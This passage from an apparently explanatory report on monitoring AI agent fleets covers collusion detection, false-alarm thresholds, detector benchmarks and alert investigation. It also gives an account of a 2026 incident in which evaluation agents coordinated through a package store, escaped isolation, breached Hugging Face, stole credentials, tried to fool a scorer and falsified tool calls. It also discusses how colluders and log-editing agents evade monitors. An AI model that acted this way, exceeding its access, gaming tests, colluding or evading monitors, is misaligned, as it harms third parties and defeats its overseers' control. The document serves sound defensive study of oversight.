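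The detector combines five measures. *Mutual information* measures how much an agent's messages help to predict the outcome, such as who wins a round, and should be near zero if the messages carry no hidden signal. An identity-shuffling test checks whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than it would be with the agents' names shuffled at random. The other three measures cover changes in wording, timing and tool use. Ghanem uses honest control episodes to set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

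The shuffling test needs care because honest agents are not always interchangeable. A supplier with low costs will win more often than its rivals even if it doesn't collude, so the monitor should swap names only among suppliers with similar costs.

Ghanem's paper has no measured results. It labels every figure in its results tables an illustrative placeholder, including those for monitors that see only half or a quarter of the activity. What it does offer is a theoretical limit on recall:

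recall ≤ α + √(ρε/2)

Here α is the false-positive rate, ρ is the share of the colluders' messages that the monitor sees, and ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding activity, a measure of how different the two distributions are. With α at 1%, the limits are:

| Difference between honest and colluding activity (ε) | All messages seen | Half seen | A quarter seen |
|---|---|---|---|
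| 0.005 | 6% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 36% | 26% |

These are upper bounds, and a real detector may do much worse. If colluders imitate honest activity perfectly, ε is zero and recall cannot exceed the false-positive rate. Tavakkoli and colleagues state the same limit for their setting, and suggest complementing detection with tighter permissions and less revealing responses.

The formula's treatment of partial observation also assumes that each message adds its own share of evidence. If messages repeat the same clue, a monitor that sees a quarter of them may do better than the formula predicts. Evidence that depends on pairs of agents is lost faster as coverage falls, because a monitor that sees half the agents sees only about a quarter of the pairs.

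*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that reads the models' activations. A simple classifier scores each agent, and a group statistic combines the scores without information about which agents might be colluding. The researchers trained the classifiers on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which colluding agents signalled to each other covertly. The best statistic for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

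No single statistic was best across all tasks, so a company that had to choose one in advance might get worse results. The researchers had also instructed the agents to collude, and the classifiers transferred only partly to settings where collusion emerged without instructions. In one of those settings, agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading transcripts would not have been a good substitute.

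### Why innocent agents behave alike

Agents that share a model and a prompt often make the same choice without communicating. Outside events also lead agents to act alike. If a courier goes on strike, the invented company's refund agents may all start approving refunds for late parcels within the same hour and explain their decisions in nearly identical words.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that separates shared inputs from communication. Agents in groups of nine chose between two resources. In one condition, all nine prompts in a group contained the same random number, and in another, each contained a different number. The researchers used the same set of prompts in both conditions and changed only which group received which prompt. In one comparison, giving the agents different numbers barely changed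 how many chose resource A overall (158 of 216, against 160 when the numbers were the same), but it made the choices within groups more varied. A shared detail can therefore make agents look coordinated even if it has no effect on their average behaviour.

The same problem arises with real agents known to have communicated. Between May and July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a public German wiki as a message board to share answers to research questions. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, examined whether newcomers learned a shared labelling format from earlier posts. Of the newcomers that adopted the format, 40.2% had previously requested other pages containing it, compared with 31.7% of those that did not adopt it. Lütje first took this as evidence that newcomers had learned the format from posts, but withdrew the claim because the agents' choice of pages and shared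 habits could also explain the difference.

### Separating coordination from coincidence with a control group

A control group shows how similar agents are when they have no opportunity or reason to coordinate. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported strategic cooperation among social media influence campaigns run by thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) compared such campaigns with ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics at the same time, and no pair of states differed significantly from these controls. For instance, the apparent link between Qatar and the joint Egyptian and Emirati campaigns had a *p*-value of 0.49 for reposts, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise about half the time by chance. This removes most of the evidence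 that the states cooperated, although they may still have done so.

A company can run a better control experiment on AI agents than on people, because it can copy the agents. If twelve refund agents behave suspiciously alike, the company could give their cases to twelve fresh copies that cannot communicate with each other. If the copies behave just as similarly, the resemblance need not be due to communication. The behaviour could still be harmful, for example if all twelve cases contain the same hidden instruction.

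### How a shuffled-time test works

A monitor can also build a comparison from the suspicious agents' own records by breaking any link between their timing. For example, to test whether two agents act on the same customer accounts at suspiciously similar times:

1. Measure the average gap between one agent's action on an account and the other's next action on it.
2. Shuffle the times of their actions, but keep how often each agent acted on each account.
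3. Measure the average gap again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Calculate p = (r + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and r is the number that gave a gap at least as short as the real one.

If 4 of 999 shuffles do so, *p* is 0.005. The difficult part is deciding what else the shuffle should preserve. If both agents work only from nine to five and the shuffle spreads their actions over the whole day, their shared working hours will look like coordination.

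In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compared four shuffles on 26 known influence operations. They tested seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link, and estimated how often the signal was strong enough for a fast test to detect the group.

| What the shuffle preserves about timing | Cases with a strong enough signal |
|---|---|
| The overall period of activity | 84% |
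| Each account's own active period | 81% |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | 54% |
| When accounts in general acted on the item | 36% |

The last shuffle suits news events best because its baseline allows for many accounts reacting at once. However, it can also hide real coordination, because if colluders produce most of the activity on an item, their timing becomes the expected pattern.

Partial observation weakens these tests too. For one fast method, Iannucci and colleagues give the condition for detecting a group of *k* agents among *n*:

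μ > √n / (k − 1)

The signal strength μ is the average of −ln(*p*) − 1 over all pairs in the group. For 12 colluders among 200 agents, μ must exceed 1.29, which corresponds to a typical *p*-value of about 0.10 per pair. If the monitor sees only 100 agents, including 6 of the colluders, μ must exceed 2, which corresponds to a typical *p*-value of about 0.05. These thresholds come from an approximation for large populations that treats pairs as independent.

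A tight cluster of similar accounts is not proof of coordination either. Iannucci and colleagues found clusters denser than chance in nearly every case, whether or not they matched the real operation. When they combined all seven kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts they picked out belonged to the operation, depending on which shuffle they used.

Combining weak signals can still help. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured how much accounts shared the same posts, hashtags and links, then compared each pair's similarity with that of random, equally active pairs. Two pairs in one dataset had almost the same similarity, about 0.74, but *p* was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, because busy accounts overlap more by chance.

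Multiplying the *p*-values across all signals and partners gave an average AUROC of about 0.75 over nine datasets, compared with about 0.63 for the strongest signal and partner alone. But the results ranged from 0.34, worse than guessing, to nearly 1. The product is useful for ranking accounts, but it is not a valid *p*-value because the signals overlap.

A mistake in preparing the data can make a test against shuffled data meaningless. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) looked for coordination in the German wiki's records by counting edits that different agents made to the same page close together in time. The first attempt gave a *p*-value of 0.0005, but Murtuza had already removed every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore involved different agents, so no shuffle could produce a higher count.

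After the correction, edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent, the opposite of the expected result. The corrected test would have missed the agents' coordination, even though they coordinated openly on the wiki and Murtuza identified relay messages in 31.6% of the edits examined.

A company should therefore also test its method on data with known coordination. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) reports no coordinated pairs in either real or time-shuffled data, and treats this as confirmation that the method is sound. This result shows that the method didn't raise false alarms on the shuffled data, but a method that never detects anything would give the same result.

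## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Misbehaviour is so rare that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 of the invented company's 50,000 runs a day are bad, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, it flags 4.5 bad runs and about 500 of the 49,995 normal ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true.

The general formula is:

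precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the *base rate* (the share of runs that are bad), r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all five bad runs would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be true, the detector can raise only 4.5 false alarms a day, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector had 70% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be true. If the false-positive rate were one in 1,000, about 2% would be true, even with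 perfect recall. The anomaly detectors whose published results he examined had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this example.

The base rate also depends on what the company counts as misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Serious misrepresentation of success and serious evasion of monitoring each occurred in around 2% of sessions. If 2% of the fleet's runs were bad, the same detector would flag 900 bad runs and 490 normal ones, a precision of 65%. A company that wants to detect both exaggerated reports and theft should therefore calculate precision separately for each.

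### From review capacity to a threshold

Suppose the company's investigators can check 50 alerts a day. Nearly all of these will be false, so the company can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 50 in 50,000, or 0.1%. It scores a large set of normal runs and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets thresholds this way. The method needs no examples of misbehaviour, and its false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. The rate can shift if normal behaviour changes, so the company has to reset the threshold whenever it replaces the baseline.

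The set of normal runs must be large. With 10,000 runs, only ten lie above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.17%, or 25 to 85 alerts a day. Investigators could be left idle or overwhelmed. A single undetected bad run in the set would also be one of those ten and raise the threshold.

Some scores are too coarse to achieve the chosen false alarm rate. Suppose a language model grades each run from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.5% of normal runs. The company then can't set a threshold that gives 50 false alarms a day, because every threshold gives either at least 250 or no alarms at all.

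*PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem in a system that warns of failures while an agent is still working. Its thresholds were set to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%. In 25 of 48 experiments, the system raised no alerts because successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the limit. In the clearest success, the system caught 84% of failures with a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Another setting on the same benchmark exceeded the limit, with a rate of 11.2%.

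A detector's recall means little without its false-positive rate. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports one detector's recall at four permitted false-positive rates. The last two columns apply those results to the invented fleet.

| False-positive rate allowed | Recall | False alarms a day | Bad runs found a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 500 | 1.3 |
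| 5% | 44% | 2,500 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 44% | 5,000 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 69% | 10,000 | 3.5 |

Going from 5% to 10% would double the work and find nothing more.

### Weighing the cost of a miss

Review capacity limits which thresholds the company can use now, but the cost of a miss may justify hiring more investigators. Suppose a review costs £5 and the company can choose between three thresholds for an invented detector. The last two columns each show the daily cost of reviews plus the losses from bad runs the detector misses.

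| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Reviews a day | Total cost if a miss costs £400 | Total cost if a miss costs £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01% | 50% | 7.5 | £1,040 | £100,000 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 70% | 53.5 | £870 | £60,300 |
| Low | 1% | 90% | 504.5 | £2,720 | £22,500 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds one more bad run a day and adds 451 reviews, which cost £2,255. This is worth doing only if missing a bad run costs more than that. A fraudulent £400 refund costs less, but the theft of 4,000 customer records probably costs more. The company could therefore use a lower threshold for agents that can export customer data than for agents that can only issue small refunds.

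This calculation assumes that investigators examine the 500th alert as carefully as the first. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he concludes from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants that most would completely lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time. Even with the high threshold, two-thirds of the alarms in the table are false. The company could hide known bad runs among the alerts to measure how many its investigators recognise.

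### How many tests multiply false alarms

If a measurement follows a bell curve, a three-sigma limit flags 0.27% of normal runs, or 135 a day. A monitor that tracks 20 measurements gives each run 20 chances to cause a false alarm. If the measurements are independent, the share of normal runs that cause at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0027)²⁰ = 5.3%

That is about 2,600 runs a day. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If the monitor compares each of the 1,000 agents with its group every hour on 20 measurements, it makes 480,000 comparisons a day, and about 1,300 will cross the limits by chance.

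That average is the same whether or not the measurements are independent, but related measurements make false alarms cluster. Long conversations tend to involve more record lookups, tool calls and tokens, so a single one may set off three alarms at once.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 20 measurements and a permitted rate of 0.1%, each measurement can flag at most 0.005% of normal runs. This raises the limit for each measurement from 3.3 to 4.1 standard deviations, which is stricter than necessary if the measurements are related. The new limit also assumes that the data follow a bell curve even at its extreme ends, which real data often don't.

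A better method is to reduce the measurements to one score, such as the largest of the 20 z-scores, and set its threshold from normal runs as before. Those runs show how often the largest score is high by chance, so the threshold allows for any relationship between the measurements. If the monitor scores a run again after every step, the company can use the highest score the run reaches. Either way, each useless measurement raises the threshold and makes the detector less sensitive to the useful ones.

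### Scoring each agent once a day

If the company scores each agent once a day, it has 1,000 cases to score instead of 50,000. A false-positive rate of 1% would then produce about ten false alarms a day. Assuming a recall of 90%, precision would be 31% if the five bad runs came from five different agents, and 8% if they all came from one.

The company needs a separate daily score with its own threshold, because grouping the existing alarms by agent would put too many honest agents under suspicion. If a detector flags 1% of normal runs, an honest agent with 50 runs in a day has about a 40% chance of at least one flag, so roughly 400 agents would be under suspicion every day.

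A daily score is good at detecting repeated misbehaviour. If an agent makes a few extra lookups in every run, the average of 50 runs reveals them much more clearly than any single run, because chance variation in the average is about seven times smaller. But a single payment to a stranger may stand out in its own run and barely change the daily average. Waiting for the daily score also delays the alarm.

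Axelsson recommends different units of analysis for different detectors and types of intrusion. The invented company could score both runs and agents and divide its 50 daily reviews between them.

### When a second stage helps

A second stage examines only the flagged runs, so it can use methods that would be impractical to run on the whole fleet. If the language model that reviewed alerts in Canale's simulated company performed the same way here, it would cut the fleet's false alarms from 500 to 50, but it would also cut the true alarms from 4.5 to between 2.5 and 3.1.

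In the cost example, the medium threshold alone also produces 50 false alarms but finds 3.5 bad runs. A company should therefore check whether a stricter threshold would do as well before adding a second stage. A second stage is more likely to help if it uses evidence the first lacked, such as the order behind a payment or the agent's authorisation for an unusual task.

### Results from Snowflake and OpenAI

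Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged in internal use. The detector reads an agent's whole sequence of actions and looks for people who misuse agents for cyber attacks. It does not compare agents with a group baseline.

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

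The confirmed cases make up 3.4% of the total. If all 28 candidate and unresolved cases proved real, the figure would be 8%. Most of the rest was legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks.

Snowflake says these results do not measure production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used a conservative standard and 26 cases remained unresolved. The company intends to sell the detector, so independent figures would be more convincing.

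A second account, Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, describes a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One case was real, as an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that looked like a network scan. Per-person precision was one in three, which isn't directly comparable with the 3.4% for sessions because the two tests used different data.

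The detector now processes about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. Snowflake does not report how many of these flags are correct.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in March from much more traffic. Over five months, a language model read tens of millions of internal coding runs, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged suspicious ones for human review. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. Apart from such tests, no conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

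At most about one run in 10,000 therefore led to a moderate alert. This is close to the false-positive rate that the invented fleet needs, but it includes true alerts as well as false ones. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, which could still be tens of thousands of runs.

These figures also predate the July attack on Hugging Face. It began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. A good record on coding runs is weak evidence about activity that nobody was monitoring.

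### Why these figures don't give recall

The bad runs a detector missed can't be counted from its alerts alone. With Snowflake's 21 confirmed cases, recall would be about 90% if the detector had missed two others, and 10% if it had missed 189.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only the cases they notice, and a monitor is most useful for catching the rest. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

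Estimating recall requires examining runs that the detector did not flag. In its trial with engineering staff, Snowflake had three language models review every trace, and people reviewed the traces on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but it can overlook cases where all three models make the same mistake. Snowflake does not say how many misses it found.

OpenAI has since added random checks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the first layer of OpenAI's expanded system reads the models' activations, and 5% of the activity it clears still goes to a second review. Some of the most sensitive activity goes straight to the second review.

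Random checks find few missed bad runs when misbehaviour is very rare. If the invented company's detector misses one bad run every two days, checking 5% of unflagged runs would add about 2,500 reviews a day and find one miss every 40 days. The company could find more by checking a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold, but it would still need some random checks to find misses with low scores.

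### MAADBench: errors with known labels

A benchmark can supply the missing labels. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solve computer-generated escape rooms. One agent picks out a real clue among fakes and finds the right instrument, such as a thermometer. Another solves the maths or coding problem in the clue, and a third uses the answer to adjust the instrument's reading. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles, because solving one can lock another.

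The generator creates each room together with its correct answers, so a program can label every action right or wrong without human reviewers. Researchers refresh the benchmark by generating new rooms and running them with newer models, which also makes it hard for a model to memorise the rooms.

There are up to about 10³⁷ possible rooms, but they are less varied than that number suggests, because much of it comes from details such as the 86,400 possible readings of a clock. The maths problems come from a fixed public set of 1,319, which a model could memorise.

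Ma and colleagues generated 5,200 traces with five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They evaluated detectors on 17,180 actions, 19.7% of which were wrong. The detectors included general statistical methods, graph methods, language models, and the multi-agent detectors G-Safeguard and BlindGuard.

| Labels available to the detector | Best result (AUC) | Worst result (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
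| None | Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model: 0.60 | Local outlier factor: 0.38 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a graph method: 0.70 | BlindGuard: 0.42 |
| A few anomalies | DeepSAD, a neural network: 0.80 | GGAD, a graph method: 0.52 |
| All training actions | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees: 0.88 | Support vector machine: 0.80 |

A company that has never confirmed a case of misbehaviour can use only the first two rows of the table. With a few labelled cases, it could also use the third, so investigators should record their verdicts in a form suitable for training the detector.

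Even the best detector, XGBoost, would be unusable in the invented fleet. Its published scores imply a recall of about 59% and a false-positive rate of about 9%, which would mean 4,500 false alarms a day. Ma and colleagues also set each detector's threshold using the number of anomalies in the test data, a number that a deployed monitor would not know.

The way the researchers split the data also made the test easier than deployment. They assigned individual actions to the training and test sets at random, so actions from the same run could appear in both. For many detectors, the description of an action included the text of all earlier actions in the run, so some test cases closely resembled training cases. Holding out whole rooms and at least one model would be more realistic.

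The anomalies were also mistakes the agents made in their tasks, such as wrong arithmetic or choosing a fake clue, not attempts to do harm. The results are evidence about detecting errors, so a detector that did badly here might still detect theft. When one error led to others, the detectors caught an average of 29% of the first errors and 47% of errors in the middle of the chain. Early detection may therefore be harder than overall scores suggest.

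### A test on the company's own records

No public benchmark has the invented company's tasks, tools or gaps in its records. It should therefore test the detector on its own data before relying on it:

1. **Replay normal periods.** Feed several weeks of records to the detector in their original order, and let it update its baseline as it would in service. Include a model update and a busy season. Count the alarms per day for each role.
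2. **Inject known misbehaviour.** Have copies of the agents misbehave in a test environment, then add their records to the replay. Vary the scale, for example by copying 20, 200 and 4,000 customer records, to find the smallest theft that the detector catches.
3. **Include unusual but legitimate work.** Use 60-item returns, a courier strike, new agents and authorised security tests. Report their false-positive rate separately. If the detector flagged all 50 unusual runs in a day of 50,000, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.
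4. **Hold out whole attack types and time periods.** For example, tune the detector on payment fraud from January to March, then test it on data theft in April.
5. **Remove data sources one at a time.** First retrain the detector without the source, to find out how much the source contributes. Then remove the source only during the test, to find out what happens if a recorder fails.
6. **Measure delay.** Record the time from the first bad action to the alarm, and from the alarm to the start of a human review.

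For the second step, the company needs to choose attacks likely to be hard to detect. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* (2026), the software researcher Chetan Arora names four that current monitors tend to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, agents that edit their own logs, and use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. He also recommends flagging agents that try another route after being denied access.

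The company can inject far more misbehaviour than would occur naturally, because recall does not depend on the base rate. It needs many cases to estimate recall reliably. If the detector catches 27 of 30 cases, for example, the true recall could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The company should spread the cases over separate replays, since too many in one comparison group would distort the baseline.

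Measuring false-positive rates takes even more data. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reports no false alarms on 80 examples of legitimate reasoning, and rightly treats this as evidence only that the rate is below 3.8%. That figure comes from the *rule of three*, under which a detector that raises no false alarms in *n* independent cases probably has a false-positive rate below 3/*n*. To show that its rate is below 0.009%, the invented company would need about 33,000 normal runs without a false alarm. Its fleet produces that many in a day, but one day would not include the changes that cause many false alarms.

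The company should hold out some attack types for testing because detectors often do worse on unfamiliar ones, as happened in the experiment with up to 10,000 identities. Axelsson noted the same problem in an American defence agency's tests of intrusion detectors, where recall fell sharply on new attacks but false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms stayed low only because the normal traffic in the test was too similar to the training data. The company should therefore hold out time periods as well.

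Average delay can be misleading if it leaves out missed attacks. Suppose one detector catches five of ten attacks after an hour and four more after 20 hours, while another catches only the first five. The second has an average delay of one hour and the first of more than nine, although the first is better. The share of all attacks caught within an hour, a day and a week is more informative.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors. In one test, OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack with its expanded monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents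 escaped their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The replay is evidence that the new system can detect that attack, but the attack was not held out, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to it. Diario TI adds that no independent validation has appeared. A real incident in September is better evidence about detection delay. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way.

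## Investigating an alert, and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Suppose an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. because one of the invented company's deliveries agents has exported 4,000 customer records, when similar agents export none. The person on call has to find out whether the agent is misbehaving without destroying the evidence, for example by restarting the agent and losing its memory. A sensible order of work is:

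1. Preserve the records. Copy the agent's trace, memory, instructions and model version to storage the agent can't write to, along with the database, gateway and network logs. Suspend any scheduled deletion.
2. Check the data source. See whether the database's own log also shows 4,000 exported records, because duplicated log entries could cause the same alarm.
3. Compare the activity with the agent's version and assigned task. Find out whether the agent received an update that night, and whether anyone asked for the export, perhaps because the company is changing couriers.
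4. Look for the same sign in other agents. Search all agents' records for the address that received the data, and search past alerts for the same systems.
5. Limit permissions. Here, that means withdrawing the agent's ability to export data and connect to outside addresses.
6. Decide whether the cause was misbehaviour, authorised work or a recording fault, or mark the case unresolved. Write down who decided and why.
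7. Feed the verdict back to the detector, and keep misbehaviour out of the baseline.

The investigator will close most cases at step 3 if the company's alerts resemble Snowflake's, which came mainly from authorised work. But an agent can take unauthorised actions during an authorised task. If someone did ask for an export, the investigator still has to check that the agent sent the right records to the right place.

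Software can do some of the work of investigating an alert. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's investigative agent checks the purpose of an evaluation, reads the flagged agent's transcripts and reconstructs the sequence of events.

### When to restrict an agent before the cause is known

Step 5 should come sooner if waiting is likely to cost more than restricting the agent:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is true, L is the loss the agent could still cause during the investigation, and C is the cost of the restriction. With the medium threshold in the earlier cost example, 3.5 of 53.5 daily alerts were true, so p is about 6.5%. If the agent could steal another £40,000 of records, the expected loss is about £2,600. Pausing it for two hours delays about four runs, which the other 199 copies can take over, so the company should pause it at once.

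The expected loss from a suspected £400 refund fraud is £26, so it is enough to hold the agent's payments until someone has reviewed them. Pausing all 200 refund agents would stop all refunds, so it needs stronger evidence, such as the same warning sign in several agents.

An agent that may be able to alter logs, change its own permissions or recruit other agents should lose those abilities immediately. The damage it could do with them is hard to estimate, and the investigation may depend on those same logs, permissions and agents.

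Under the plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds. Diario TI reports that after a training run reached the internet in September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

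A restriction should also cover every agent that may be involved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that when Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials in July, some of the agents noticed and one told the others. Finding every copy can take days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the attack, but found another version still running on 29 July. It is now developing tools that can stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

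### Keeping misbehaviour out of the baseline

If the deliveries agent was stealing records, the company should remove from the baseline all of the agent's data since the misbehaviour began, which may be long before the alarm. At OpenAI, the first known file that agents left in the package store dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led to the discovery. On the day of that alert, the 90-day baseline Sharif proposes would have contained almost no data from before that date.

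Excluding every flagged run would also be a mistake. Suppose the threshold is the score that 0.1% of normal runs exceed. If the company deletes those runs and calculates a new threshold from the rest, about 0.2% of normal runs will exceed it, and false alarms will rise from 50 to 100 a day. Another round would raise them to 150. The company should therefore keep authorised runs in the data, but label them with their task so that one approved export doesn't make exports normal for every deliveries agent. It should leave runs out while they are unresolved.

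The company also has to remove what the bad run left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. The company should save a copy of the agent's memory and any shared files the agent wrote to, then clear them.

If the company trains models on its agents' runs, it should also exclude bad runs from the training data. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training for exploiting faults in their environment, which reinforced the behaviour.

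### What happened between May and July 2026

The incident involved ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit specified weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. They used the store to post messages to each other and later to reach the internet.

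Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By then, OpenAI staff had already seen three sets of warning signs. The table includes these signs and the two later events that led to the discovery.

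| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal research network | A security monitoring tool, then responders | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
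| 5 July | The package store had failed, and someone had created an unauthorised user and changed settings | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI rebuilt the store and blocked the known weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The public | On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as its customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
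| 19 July | Unusual requests involving the store's access roles | A security monitoring tool, then responders | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

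### Why the early signals did not stop the evaluation

OpenAI's report does not name the team that saw the activity in May, say whether that team told anyone else, or explain the decision on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for containing essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that scanning a network looks like normal behaviour in a hacking test, although the agents' task was to attack assigned targets, which did not include the internal research network.

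On 5 July, the responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package store. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and removed the shared credentials from new research workloads. These steps dealt with the weaknesses they knew about, but not with the agents' tendency to look for others. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

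The incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was, even though the responders on 27 June had already identified the board. Searching past alerts for the same system, as in step 4, could have connected the two cases.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on these evaluations.

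OpenAI claims only that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that. Stopping the run on 27 June would have removed the agents in that run, but similar behaviour had appeared in training since May. Without a wider search, the attack might still have happened later.

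OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would help in cases like these only if staff interpret "false positive" strictly. On 27 June, staff had an explanation for the alert, but the scan was real. An alert should count as a false positive only if the activity did not happen or the agent was authorised to do it.

The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets. If the rule had applied and staff had been unable to clear the alert, they would have paused the evaluation at about 12:33. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have prevented the credential theft.

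### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They were not paid, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information from their report. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

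| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agents launched in the ExploitGym experiments | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Messages and files they sent | Over 70,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Examined transcripts with falsified tool calls | At least 96 of about 1,300 (about 7%) |

Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so the 7% is not an estimate for the whole fleet. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

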